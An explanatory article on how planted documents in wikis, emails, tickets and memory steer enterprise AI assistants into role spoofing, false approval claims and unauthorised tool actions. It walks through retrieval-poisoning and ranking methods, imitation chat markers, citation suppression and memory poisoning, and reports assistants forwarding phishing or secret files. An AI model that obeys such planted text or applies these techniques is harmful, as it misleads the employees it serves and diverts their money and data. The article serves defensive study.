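# How planted documents make enterprise AI assistants impersonate people

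## How an enterprise assistant uses documents, and three ways it can impersonate someone

An enterprise assistant is a language model application that answers questions and performs tasks using an organisation's own documents, messages and tools. Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside programs such as Word and Teams, is a prominent example. People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees* cites a Microsoft figure that more than 80% of Fortune 500 companies actively use AI agents, a wider category of systems that take actions as well as answer questions.

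These assistants are useful because they read what people in the organisation write. But an outsider or disgruntled insider who can put text where the assistant will find it, such as in a wiki page, an email or a comment on a ticket, can word that text to steer the assistant. A planted document is any stored text that someone wrote or altered for this purpose. Among other harms, it can make the assistant mix people up. The assistant may give a stranger's words a manager's authority, a director may appear to have approved something she never saw, or a company log may show an employee making a change she never wanted.

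### One request, from sign-in to action

Suppose an employee in an accounts department asks the assistant how to pay a supplier. She has already signed in. According to Microsoft, Copilot uses the same multifactor authentication (a password plus a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone) that her company has set up for its other Microsoft services, so the software has good evidence of who is asking.

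Next, software searches a document store for passages relevant to the request and adds them to the model's input before the model answers. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Copilot searches only the emails, chats and documents that the signed-in user has permission to open. These permissions can be broader than anyone intended, and People Matters lists the usual reasons: outdated sharing settings, public links, and groups whose members have too many rights. But even correctly set permissions control only who may read a document. They don't verify who wrote it or whether its contents are true, and an attacker who wants a document read will share it with everyone.

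*ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024), a study of attacks on Copilot, describes the common method for picking passages out of thousands of readable files. Software cuts the documents into blocks and converts each block into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that passages on similar subjects lie close together. It converts the request in the same way and fetches the nearest blocks. For the supplier question, those might be the supplier's wiki page, an old invoice email and a paragraph of the payments policy. Because nearness reflects similarity of subject, a forged page about the supplier's bank details can be as near as the real one, and nearer if the forger guessed how people in accounts phrase the question.

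The application then joins the company's standing instructions to the assistant, the employee's question and the fetched passages into one text. Microsoft calls tying an answer to retrieved information "grounding". The model receives the text as "a single continuous stream of tokens" (words or fragments of words), according to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026). Markers in the stream label each stretch with a role, such as system, user, assistant or tool, but they don't enforce a separation between the roles. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt.

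The sign-in identified the employee, and the file store may well have recorded who created each page, but that information can be lost at this stage. Unless a developer passes it along and makes the system's behavior depend on it, the model has only the text to work from.

The model writes an answer, and the application returns it to the employee, often with links to its source pages. Some assistants can also make tool calls, in which the model's output triggers another program to send a message, edit a record or start a payment. Each call runs under an account, often through delegated access, which lets the assistant call other systems with the employee's rights.

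### The people and accounts involved

Five parties have an identity that matters in this exchange, and very different kinds of evidence stand behind each.

| Party | In the supplier example | What establishes the identity |
|---|---|---|
| The person asking | The employee in accounts | Her sign-in |
| The document's real author | Whoever wrote the page about the supplier | The file store's record, if anyone consults it |
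| The document's claimed author or approver | The finance director, whom the page names | The words on the page and nothing else |
| The company running the assistant | Her employer | The standing instructions it supplies to the model |
| The account that calls other systems | The employee's own, or one set up for the assistant | The credentials that those systems accept |

Nobody usually needs the table, because notes attributed to the finance director do come from the director. But suppose a contractor with editing rights on the wiki adds a page with new bank details for the supplier, listing an account that the contractor controls. The page also states that the finance director has approved the change, although the director has never heard of it.

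The contractor broke no access rule in creating that page, but he had no authority to direct the assistant that read it. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction between permission to publish content and authority to direct the user's agent. The paper deals with outside sellers, whose product pages a personal assistant reads while helping someone choose. In its tests, with GPT-5 as the assistant, planted seller text raised the rate at which users accepted the seller's chosen product by between 33.7 and 77.4 percentage points on average, depending on the test environment. All of those users were simulated, so the figures are weak evidence of how often real buyers would give in, but they do show how much influence a seller can gain by publishing text that an assistant reads. Similarly, hundreds of people in a company may have the right to edit a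 wiki page without having the right to change where the company sends its money.

### Indirect prompt injection and the confused deputy

Two ideas from computer security describe what the contractor is trying to do. One concerns how his text influences the assistant, and the other whose authority he uses.

Prompt injection got its name in 2022. In most early cases, people typed into their own chat window to make a model ignore its instructions. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the name indirect prompt injection to attacks in which someone other than the user steers a model through text it reads while working for the user. They built mock applications on OpenAI's models, with simulated tools for search, email, an address book and memory, and also tested Bing Chat, then Microsoft's new search assistant. Instructions placed in retrieved material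 steered the models. Bing Chat would end a conversation when a user typed certain kinds of forbidden prompt, but it complied when the same sort of text reached it through a web page. These demonstrations used models that are now long out of date and gave worked examples rather than success rates, but the supplier page uses the same route.

David C gives an office example. A recruiter's assistant scores CVs against a job description, and one candidate hides a sentence in his CV telling the assistant to approve him. He has no access to the recruiter's software, but he can still give the assistant instructions because it reads his CV.

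The second, older idea appears in *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells what Hardy calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, the program that translates source code into a form a machine can run, kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the operators gave it permission to write files there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user entered the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's permission instead, so the debugging output replaced the billing records.

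Hardy looked for a faulty line of code and found none. The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until somebody gave the compiler its extra permission. The compiler then ran with "authority stemming from two sources", the user's and its own, and had no way to specify which to use for each file. His remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and a user with no right to write to the billing file would have no capability for it to give.

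A confused deputy is a program with legitimate permissions that someone without them gets it to use on their behalf. An assistant that changes a supplier's bank details because of the contractor's page fits this description, with two differences. At Tymshare, the person who ran the program caused the damage, but in the supplier case the person making the request is the victim of a third party whose text the software fetched. The compiler also received its file name through an input meant for file names, whereas a language model receives requests and documents in the same stream. This is why David C calls such models "inherently confusable". He argues that designers can repair a classical confused deputy, but with a model they can only reduce the chance of confusion and the damage it does. This is an expert's judgement, not a proof, but it agrees with Hardy's experience that the useful repair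 lay outside the deputy's own reasoning.

Some writers, including RoyChowdhury and colleagues, use "confused deputy" more loosely. They apply it when an untrusted employee's document makes an assistant give a false answer to coworkers who trust it, even though no permission is misused. The strict sense is more useful here because a false answer and an unauthorised change call for different protections.

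### Impersonation toward the model, a reader and another system

The supplier page can produce three sorts of impersonation. They differ in who, or what, accepts the false identity.

If part of the page reads like a further message from the employee, asking for older payment pages to be left out, the model may accept it as one. Security researchers call this role spoofing, which means making text from a document look to the model like a message from the user or another trusted role. The line about the finance director is instead an authority claim, a statement inside a document that something is official or approved when the document's author had no power to make it so. Both give the contractor's words someone else's authority. Ye and colleagues note that a request to transfer funds is routine from a manager but could be catastrophic from a stranger, and their experiments indicate that models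 judge who is speaking largely by how the text sounds. According to TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, researchers at Cato AI Labs used a flaw in Copilot to make it treat the contents of a received email as authority over its actions and send information out without first asking the user. Microsoft has since patched the flaw, and the researchers found no sign that attackers had used it.

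The employee asks her question, and the assistant gives her the new account number and says the finance director has approved it. Or it drafts a note to the treasury team with the director's name at the bottom. She might have questioned the same information on an unfamiliar wiki page, but she may accept it here because it comes from the company's own tool.

*Microsoft's AI Copilot can be weaponized as an 'automated phishing machine'* (Lazzaro, 2024) describes a close precedent, which Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security firm Zenity, demonstrated at the Black Hat conference. An outsider emails someone at the company and presents his own bank details as those of a trusted business partner. When an employee later asks Copilot for the partner's details, Copilot finds the email, and the money goes to the outsider, who has not broken into any account. Zenity Labs reports that MITRE ATLAS,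 a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has added a case study of financial transaction hijacking through Copilot. The demonstration was a proof of concept, and Lazzaro adds that it is not evidence that criminals are doing this widely.

False content alone does not always work. RoyChowdhury and colleagues had a fictional saleswoman plant a report of collapsing sales, while her manager's genuine report showed growth. When the sales director asked, Copilot presented both reports with links. The researchers counted this as a failed attack because anyone would suspect that one report was wrong, and their later attempts added text meant to control what Copilot showed. In the supplier case, a forged document alone might likewise leave the employee with two account numbers and a reason to call and check which is right.

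In the third kind of impersonation, another system accepts the false identity. If the assistant can write to the company's supplier register, it may replace a supplier's account number, and the register will log the change under the employee's name. The next payment run then sends the money to the new account, without any person having to be deceived. In one of the mock applications that Greshake and colleagues built, an email assistant read an incoming message with planted instructions, looked up the user's contacts and forwarded the message to them. In a real office, the recipients would have seen an email from a colleague.

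Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft describe a variant that is harder to notice in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025). Alice asks her assistant to draft a reply to an email from Bob that contains hidden instructions. The assistant searches with Alice's access rights, and the reply sent under her name contains information Bob isn't allowed to see, disguised so that he can decode it. The researchers report that such an attack can succeed even when a person reviews both Bob's email and the draft.

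One attack will often combine several of these impersonations, with the model's mistake leading to the false answer or the unwanted change. But each can occur without the others, as small changes to the supplier example show.

Suppose the page passes itself off to the model as the employee's own message, and its only effect is that the summary omits the payments policy. The model has mistaken who is speaking, but the answer doesn't falsely attribute words to anyone, and no tool runs. Such inconspicuous damage is realistic. In *Microsoft Copilot’s ‘Word worm’ still works 144 days after disclosure*, Constantin (2026) reports that a researcher used hidden text in a Word file to make Copilot alter a report and copy the same text into the finished document. The harm came from the changed report and did not depend on using someone else's name.

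Even a model that never mistakes who is speaking can mislead an employee. It may treat the page as a document, obey nothing in it and accurately relay its claim that the director has approved the new account. The employee then wrongly believes that the director approved it, and if the answer leaves out the source, she cannot easily trace the error to the page.

The page could also contain only a bank account number, with no approval or instruction. The employee asks the assistant to update the supplier register to match the wiki, and it enters the contractor's number under her user account. The register now records the contractor's choice of bank account as hers, even though the model did not mistake one person for another or misreport who said what.

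So eliminating role spoofing would not affect the last two cases. Taking away the assistant's tools would protect the register, but an employee who has read the false approval could still enter the payment herself.

### Deepfakes, stolen accounts and role-play

Other kinds of false identity produce similar headlines but work differently. A deepfake imitates a person's face or voice, while the supplier page contains only a typed claim, which the company's own assistant makes credible.

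Stolen accounts are easier to confuse with planted documents, because the finance team may see almost the same thing. Barracuda's *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat* (2026) describes a controlled test by the security vendor's own staff. From one employee's hijacked mailbox, the testers had Copilot write to the chief executive in that employee's style, with a link that captured the executive's login session. They then asked Copilot for upcoming payments, found a $247,500 transfer awaiting approval, and had it draft a request to finance, in the executive's usual tone, to change the bank details. Finance complied. The testers planted no document; they gave Copilot instructions directly, through a sign-in that the system wrongly took for the owner's. Barracuda sells protection against such attacks, and a staged test cannot show how common they are.

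In the supplier example, the employee is who she appears to be, so better sign-in protection would not guard against a page that her own search brings in. It is a sensible answer to a campaign such as Storm-2755, in which, Microsoft reports, criminals stole credentials and session tokens to reach payroll processes at Canadian organisations. Bargury's 2024 talk included both kinds of attack. Lazzaro notes that several of Bargury's demonstrations required a victim's email account, but the one with the bank details did not.

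Role-play doesn't deceive the person who asks for it. An employee preparing for a budget meeting can have the assistant answer as a sceptical finance director, and she knows the words are the assistant's because she asked for the pretence. Much the same is true of jailbreaks, in which, as Greshake and colleagues describe them, users talk a model into playing a character without restrictions. Jailbreaks can cause harm, but the user is the one directing the model. By contrast, the employee who asked how to pay a supplier didn't ask the assistant to play the finance director.

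## How a planted document reaches the assistant

Before the contractor's page can affect anyone, the company's software must add it to the index, the searchable copy of documents that the assistant consults. Then, when the employee asks how to pay the supplier, the search must rank the page above thousands of other passages. Getting a page into the index is usually easy, but getting it ranked near the top of a search is harder for some attackers than for others.

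### Who can write to the index

Employees and contractors write to wikis, shared drives and ticket systems as part of their jobs, and *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) names insiders as people who could plant text in a company's private knowledge base. Someone who takes over an employee's account can write to the same systems. A junior employee's account is enough to plant a page if it can edit the wiki, even if it can't open anything confidential.

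Outsiders may not need an account to plant a document. A customer who opens a support ticket, fills in a feedback form or emails an invoice submits text that the company may store and index. *The Attack Vector You Ship With Every Open RAG System*, a 2026 blog post on tianpan.co, lists helpdesk tickets, wiki edits, customer feedback and shared notes as entry points, and Microsoft warns about emails, attachments and files shared from outside. A stranger's ticket can end up in the same index as the company's payments policy unless someone keeps them separate.

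Read permissions do little to keep a planted document from reaching the assistant, since they control only what the employee can open. ConfusedPilot, a study of Copilot by RoyChowdhury and colleagues, describes an attacker who is an ordinary employee with no rights over the victim's other documents and who only has to share a file of her own.

Strict read permissions could slightly help a forged page. If only the treasury team can open the folder containing the genuine bank details, a search on behalf of the employee in accounts won't find them. The contractor's forged page, which he has shared with everyone, then has less to compete with in the search results.

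### How the search picks passages

An embedding model turns a text into a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which individually have no simple meaning. A simplified model might produce only three numbers, measuring how much a text is about payments, about suppliers and about anything else. The employee's question might then have the vector (4, 3, 0).

Search software commonly compares vectors by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. To calculate it, multiply the matching numbers, add up the results, and divide by the product of the two vectors' lengths:

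cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

The question's length is √(4² + 3² + 0²) = 5. The supplier's real wiki page, at (3, 4, 0), also has length 5. Multiplying their matching coordinates and adding the results gives 12 + 12 + 0 = 24, so the similarity is 24/(5 × 5), or 0.96. The search scores every passage this way and keeps the k highest. The developer chooses k, which is 3 here.

| Passage | Vector | Similarity to the question | Kept? |
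|---|---|---|---|
| The contractor's paragraph with the new account number | (8, 4, 1) | 44/45 = 0.98 | Yes |
| The supplier's real wiki page | (3, 4, 0) | 24/25 = 0.96 | Yes |
| A paragraph of the payments policy | (2, 2, 1) | 14/15 = 0.93 | Yes |
| An old invoice email from the supplier | (3, 6, 2) | 30/35 = 0.86 | No |
| Planted orders to the assistant that mention no subject | (0, 0, 5) | 0/25 = 0.00 | No |

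Without the contractor's paragraph, the invoice email would have come third. The paragraph therefore also displaced evidence against the contractor, because the email shows which account the company paid last time.

Most systems cut documents into chunks before scoring them, which can change how a planted paragraph ranks. Suppose the contractor put his paragraph at the end of a long page about an office move, and the rest of that page has the vector (0, 0, 7). Adding the paragraph's vector gives (8, 4, 8), a rough stand-in for the vector of the whole page. The page's similarity to the question is 44/60, or 0.73, which would put it fourth, behind the invoice email. If the software scores the paragraph as a separate chunk, its similarity is 0.98. Cutting up the page can also remove context. If a notice at the top warns that nobody has reviewed the page, that notice may end up in a chunk the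 model never receives.

### Off-topic and on-topic text

Many early experiments on indirect prompt injection did not test whether a search would find the malicious text. For example, a researcher might make the malicious message the latest email and then have the user ask about the latest email. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, tested whether a search would retrieve planted text without this kind of setup. They used 11 standard search collections, on subjects from finance to biomedicine, with up to 8.8 million documents each. They took 100 questions per collection, added one malicious text for each question and checked whether it appeared among the top five results.

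The planted text never reached the assistant in any of the collections. It was an instruction to give a fixed answer and, like the example in the last row of the table above, had no particular topic.

The researchers then used an algorithm to find short strings of words that move a text's vector closer to that of a given question. Adding five to ten of these tokens to the front of the same malicious text put it in the top five nearly every time on seven of the collections. Collections with many close answers to a question were harder to attack. On one set of web passages, the fifth-best genuine passage had a similarity as high as 0.82 when the attack failed, compared with an average of 0.75 when it succeeded. Strings tuned to one embedding model often worked poorly on another, so an attacker would need to know or guess which model the company uses.

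Chang and colleagues also tested the effects of the planted text, using a real archive of company email and ten questions about its contents. With one planted email per question, an assistant running on GPT-4o sent a phishing link to all of the user's contacts in more than 90% of runs. A system of several cooperating models ran planted code that stole login keys in up to 80% of runs. GPT-4o is an old model and ten questions make a small test, but the results show that an ordinary search can retrieve a planted email that then causes harm.

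The finding that the search never retrieved the plain malicious text offers little reassurance to a company worried about an insider. The contractor doesn't need an algorithm to find words that resemble a question about paying the supplier, because he can write about paying the supplier. In a comparison that supports this, Chang and colleagues repeated the user's question in the planted email instead of using a tuned string. With GPT-4o, the search found that email every time in four of the five email tests and 56% of the time in the other.

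An insider usually won't know the exact question, but he may not need to. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, varied how many of a question's words the planted documents contained. They searched two public collections, of scientific and medical texts, using keyword matching combined with a simple vector method, and examined the top ten results. Five planted documents per question made up less than 0.15% of either collection.

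For 162 longer scientific questions, planted documents containing two randomly chosen words from the question reached the top ten search results 39.5% of the time. With four words, about 40% of the question's meaningful vocabulary, they did so 89.5% of the time. When the planted text contained the whole question, a single document reached the top ten for every scientific question and 89% of the medical ones. Five such documents with malicious instructions attached also displaced genuine material, reducing the share of scientific questions with at least one relevant document in the top ten from 66% to 55%. Sung and colleagues measured only what the search returned, not how often a model would then give a false answer.

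They also tried a filter that rejects documents sharing too many words with the question. It removed the planted documents that repeated the question in full, but it could also make ordinary searches much worse, probably because genuine documents that answer a question tend to use its words too.

*PoisonedRAG* had already shown that an attacker might need only a few documents. Zou and colleagues added five planted texts per question to a collection of about 2.7 million, without seeing the other texts or querying the model. The system gave the attacker's chosen answer to 97% of the target questions. Each planted text combined wording similar to the question with a passage supporting the false answer. It contained no instructions to the model, which treated the false passage as information.

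That system was simpler than many that companies now run, which often add a reranker, a second model that reads the question together with each retrieved passage and reorders the passages. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, repeated the *PoisonedRAG* attack on systems with and without chunking and reranking. The attack succeeded on 84% to 93% of questions without these steps, depending on the model and the collection, and on only 12% to 17% with them. Chunking often split the planted text into pieces that meant little by themselves, and the rerankers ranked passages higher if they made sense alone and answered the question directly. An attack that Nie and colleagues designed with chunking and reranking in mind succeeded more than 88% of the time in the same comparison.

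In *Semantic Chameleon*'s (2026) experiments, combining keyword and vector search blocked all the attacks of one algorithmically optimised type. This probably doesn't conflict with what Sung and colleagues found. A string tuned to shift a vector may share few words with the question, so keyword matching can filter it out, but a page about paying the supplier will rank well in both searches.

Better search systems are less likely to retrieve strange, machine-tuned text. They are a much smaller obstacle to the contractor, because a short, clear paragraph that gives the supplier's account number is just the kind of passage they are built to find.

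### ConfusedPilot and what has changed since

In 2024, RoyChowdhury and colleagues tried the insider's attack on a commercial product, Copilot for Microsoft 365, with its normal security features in place. They stored their documents in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared files, and asked Copilot questions. Their fictional saleswoman's false report had failed on its own, so they tested versions with several kinds of added text.

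One version claimed to take precedence over all other documents. Copilot then gave the sales director only the false figures and never mentioned the manager's genuine report. The claim worked equally well at the beginning, middle or end of the file. Another version also asked, supposedly for privacy, that nobody cite it. Copilot left out the link, so the director had no easy way to find out who had written the planted document. When the researchers added a confidentiality notice, Copilot refused to answer the question, even though it could still access the manager's report. An employee could use this to hide a subject from colleagues without having permission to delete their files.

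In the team's tests, a planted document took between 74 seconds and about 12 minutes to change Copilot's answers, depending on the kind of added text and the number of files on the subject. Deleting the document didn't work immediately either, because Copilot searched a stored copy that the software updated only from time to time. After the saleswoman deleted her file, the false figures stayed in Copilot's answers for about 42 seconds, with a link that no longer worked. If she kept the file and removed only the false text, they stayed for about 74 seconds. A document can therefore influence an answer and be gone by the time anyone clicks on the source.

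The researchers repeatedly asked the same question and recorded when the answer changed. Their results show that these documents could control Copilot in 2024, but not how reliably, because the study gives no success rates.

Microsoft has changed its defences since then. In a 2026 article, it lists filters that block known patterns of prompt injection, measures to distinguish the user's instructions from outside content, and continuous monitoring for new attacks. It adds that in multiple cases, behaviour that researchers had reported earlier could no longer be reproduced. Microsoft doesn't identify those cases, so it is unclear whether the ConfusedPilot documents would still work. Such attacks may still be possible, since Constantin reported in 2026 that hidden text in Word files still altered Copilot's output 144 days after the discoverer disclosed the problem.

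### How planted text loses its source

At this stage, someone who looked hard enough could still trace the false text to the file the attacker wrote. Tracing it becomes much harder once other people and programs reuse the text.

RoyChowdhury and colleagues describe how the false figures spread after Copilot repeats them. If the sales director pastes Copilot's answer into a planning document, a second file contains the figures, and Copilot may retrieve it for the next person who asks. The figures will remain there even if the saleswoman deletes her original. The file store will correctly show that the director created the new document, so a colleague who checks the author will find someone entitled to report on sales. The same thing happens without an assistant when a well-meaning employee copies the contractor's account number from the wiki into the official payments guide.

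A summary by another program can have a similar effect. In Chang and colleagues' tests, a single assistant running on GPT-4o ran the planted code in only 2% to 4% of attempts. The rate reached 80% in a system of several models, where one read the mail and another ran code. The model running the code never received the email or the user's request, and the researchers suggest that it treated the code as harmless because it came from a trusted teammate. They didn't test this explanation separately, but it fits the way such systems divide up work, since each model gets its message from the previous model rather than from the stranger who wrote the email.

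Memory makes the problem last longer, because many assistants save facts and preferences from one conversation for use in later ones. Microsoft 365 Copilot, for instance, can keep a user's preferred formats, details of past projects and standing instructions such as a request to always cite sources. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) notes that assistants with long-term memory currently tend to keep every interaction, including those where they read emails and documents from untrusted people.

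According to *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026), the software may summarise, compress or reword text when saving it to memory. The sentence "a wiki page says the supplier has a new account" could lose its source and become "the supplier's account is" followed by the number. *MemoryDojo* (2026) describes how, in a later session, the software looks up relevant memories and adds them to the user's new request before the model starts reasoning.

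*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) describes long-term memories as "retrieved without verification of their origin". It reports an average attack success rate of about 50% across two agents for several kinds of memory poisoning, which means getting false facts or unauthorised instructions into an assistant's memory. Because this average combines different kinds of attack, it is a poor guide to any one product, but it suggests that the problem is not confined to a single badly designed system.

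Companies have tried this outside the laboratory, according to a 2026 Microsoft article. Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, designed to plant something favourable in an assistant's memory. Most of the links sat behind buttons offering to summarise a web page. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prefilled request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. All the companies were real businesses promoting themselves, and one was a security vendor.

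These companies used links rather than planted documents, and their text entered through the user's own input box. Microsoft says that instructions hidden in documents, emails and web pages can also alter an assistant's memory, but the campaign it observed didn't use that method. Microsoft counted attempts, which varied in effectiveness between assistants and over time, and it gives no figure for how many memories changed.

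Both routes have the same result when they succeed. Microsoft writes that the assistant then treats the planted text as a legitimate preference of the user. In its invented example, a chief financial officer clicks a summary button on a blog post. Weeks later, having forgotten the click, he asks the assistant to compare cloud computing suppliers. It strongly recommends the company behind the button, and he commits millions to a contract with that company.

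Copilot users can review their saved memories and delete those they don't recognise. But the employee in accounts might well recognise a note about how to pay this supplier, because she once asked about it. If the company finds the contractor's page and removes it from the wiki, the note will still be in her assistant's memory the next time she asks.

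## Why a model takes document text for the user's own words

The application labels the employee's question and the contractor's page differently in the model's input. The model may still respond to the contractor's words as if they were the employee's, because it can learn to identify the speaker from signs other than the label.

### Tokens, templates and role labels

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens and replaces each one with a number from a fixed list. The application arranges these numbers according to a chat template, a set of formatting rules that differs from model to model. In a typical template, each message consists of a start marker, a word naming the role, such as "user" or "tool", the content, and an end marker. For the supplier question, the company's standing instructions go under "system", the employee's question under "user", the model's search request under "assistant",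 and the fetched passages under "tool". The model then writes its reply.

If the markers were ordinary text, anyone could type them into a wiki page and appear to end the tool message and start a user message. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) compare this to SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form reaches a database as a command. Modern templates therefore use special tokens, which are reserved numbers that only the template should be able to insert. If a document contains the characters that spell a marker, the tokenizer should split them into several ordinary tokens. The model then receives different numbers than it would for a genuine marker, even though the two look the same on a screen.

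This protection depends on how the company or its supplier has set up the server. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that vLLM, a common program for running models, converts a marker typed into a tool result into the genuine special token. A standard tokenizer option prevents this, but only for tokens that the model's configuration declares special. The researchers found 67 distinct configurations among the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. In 33 of them, the option missed tokens that mark tool results.

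Splitting the imitation markers into ordinary tokens reduced the success of planted commands by 39 to 66 percentage points on three of the four families of open models that Zhan and colleagues tested. On the fourth, represented by Qwen3-8B, the reduction was only 8 points, because the model could still recognise the false message from its text. A company that runs its own model should check the setting that controls this splitting, but splitting alone won't stop role spoofing.

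### The instruction hierarchy

Developers train models to give the roles different amounts of authority. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) compared the models of the time to an operating system that lets every program run with full privileges. They proposed a ranking in which system messages, which come from the application's developer, have the highest privilege, followed by the user's messages, the model's own outputs, and finally tool outputs. Under this ranking, a model can use facts from a fetched page but should never follow instructions in it.

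The model should follow an instruction from a lower rank if it fits the instructions from higher ranks. If the system message sets up a car sales assistant, the model should comply when the user asks it to speak Spanish, but ignore or refuse a request to become a gardening assistant. Wallace and colleagues adopted a stricter rule for tools, that the model should ignore any instruction in a web page or other tool result.

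To teach this, they planted commands in search results and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to give the answer it would have given without the commands. The training improved resistance by up to 63% on their main tests and by up to 34% against kinds of attack it had not covered, including commands in results from tools other than a web browser. They warned that their models were probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks. GPT-3.5 Turbo is now obsolete, but developers still train models on such rankings.

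The ranking only helps if the application labels text correctly. Wallace and colleagues suggested that the developer of a summarising program put the task in the system message and the outside text in the user message. That separates the task from the text. But if an assistant also takes requests from an employee, this arrangement would give the contractor's page the same label as her question.

Even with correct labels, a model can mistake a page for a message from the user, or recognize that the page came from a tool and obey it anyway. Ye and colleagues point out that researchers can't distinguish these failures from the model's behavior alone. The difference matters for training because a model that has learned to obey its user will also obey a stranger whose text it mistakes for the user's.

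### A correct rule that training need not produce

A simple way to find out who is speaking is to go back to the most recent genuine start marker and read the role word after it. Edelman and colleagues prove that even a tiny transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can follow this rule. Their transformer has two layers with one attention head each. An attention head scores the available positions in the text and draws information mainly from those with the highest scores.

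In their design, the head in the first layer records which tokens come directly after a start marker. The head in the second layer scores each position j and reads the role at the winning position. In simplified form, the score is:

score(j) = κ·j + β·(n + s + η·f)

Here n is 1 if the token is the word "user" or "tool", s is 1 if a genuine start marker comes just before it, and f is 1 if an imitation marker does. Each is 0 otherwise. The number κ gives later positions more weight, so that the latest message takes priority, and β is large enough to stop position from outweighing everything else. The number η, between 0 and 1, sets how much an imitation marker counts.

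Suppose the input is 50 tokens long, with κ = 1 and β = 100.

| Position | Token at that position | Score if η = 0 | Score if η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | "user", after the genuine marker that opens the employee's question | 210 | 210 |
| 20 | "tool", after the genuine marker that opens the wiki page | 220 | 220 |
| 30 | "user", after an imitation marker inside the wiki page | 130 | 230 |

The model correctly reads "tool" when η is 0, because position 20 wins. When η is 1, position 30 wins, so the model reads "user" and mistakes the contractor's text for the employee's.

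Without the imitation marker, position 20 wins for any value of η. Ordinary training conversations contain no imitation markers, so a model that relies on them and a model that ignores them give identical answers. Training corrects wrong answers, so it can't favor one model over the other on these conversations.

A model can also do well on ordinary conversations by ignoring the markers and judging the source of text from its content. Short requests usually come from users, and blocks of structured data usually come from tools. Edelman and colleagues show that their small transformer can also follow this rule, weighing each word by how much more common it is in user messages than in tool results. The contractor could exploit this rule just by writing a sentence that sounds like an employee's request.

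The proof shows that a model could learn any of these rules from the same data, but not which one it will learn. Experiments suggest that models often learn shortcuts. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that models trained to distinguish system text from user text often relied on the task type or on how close the text was to the start of the input. More varied training examples reduced these shortcuts, but the researchers describe this as repeated patching rather than a deeper fix.

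### How role probes measure the confusion

Ye and colleagues wanted to measure, before a model acts, who it takes to be speaking. They used a probe, a simple classifier that works on the model's hidden states, which are the lists of numbers the model computes for each token.

The researchers trained the probe on passages of web text, putting each passage under five labels in turn: system, user, the model's private reasoning, its answer to the user, and tool. Since the words stayed the same, the probe could learn only how the label affected the hidden states. They couldn't use ordinary conversations because user messages differ from tool results in style as well as in their labels. For any token, the trained probe gave a probability for each role, and the researchers call the probability of the user role "Userness".

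They tried the probes on 200 real conversations with each of four open models, putting the users' messages under the tool label. Userness stayed between 76% and 88%, when it would have dropped to nearly zero if the models had followed the label. The probability of the tool role never rose above 20%. They also removed all the labels from a separate conversation about gardening. The probe still gave text in the style of the model's reasoning an 83% probability of being reasoning, compared with 85% when the labels were present. Because the probe had learned only the effect of labels, the writing style must produce much the same pattern inside the model as the label does.

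To connect this with harmful behaviour, Ye and colleagues wrote 212 templates around a single command to send a secret file to an outsider. They hid the resulting text in web pages that an assistant was supposed to summarise. Some templates stated that the command came from the user. These made up 24% of all templates but the entire top 5% by Userness, so claiming that the command came from the user was enough to change how the model represented it.

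They then sampled 1,000 attempts and grouped them by the Userness of the command. The assistant sent the file in 2% of attempts in the lowest group and 70% in the highest, and the rate rose almost steadily in between. They found a similar relationship when planted text imitated the model's own reasoning.

The templates may have affected the assistant in other ways too, for instance by making the command sound more official. Ye and colleagues partly address this concern by showing that userness predicted success even among templates that all claimed to come from the user, and also after they controlled for the role each template claimed. This is good evidence that confusion about roles contributes to these attacks, though other factors may contribute too. The four models tested were all open and had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the commercial models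 that many companies use.

### The same request from the user and from a document

Edelman and colleagues tested commercial models with AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated tasks for studying prompt injection. The usual attack success rate can be misleading here, since it doesn't distinguish between two reasons a model may reject a planted request. The model may recognise the source, or it may be refusing a request it would refuse from anyone.

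To separate these explanations, the researchers tested each request in two conditions. In the control condition, the real user completed an ordinary task with the assistant and then asked for the attacker's task. In the injection condition, the user asked only for the ordinary task, and a tool result contained the attacker's request, written as a new user message with imitation markers. For each model, they used more than 100 random pairs of tasks from AgentDojo's workplace set. The injection rate divided by the control rate shows how much of the user's influence the planted text had.

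| Model | Ratio | Followed the planted text | Followed the real user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.1% | 22.0% | 34.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.9% | 43.2% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.6% | 61.7% | 66.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 47.8% | 49.8% |
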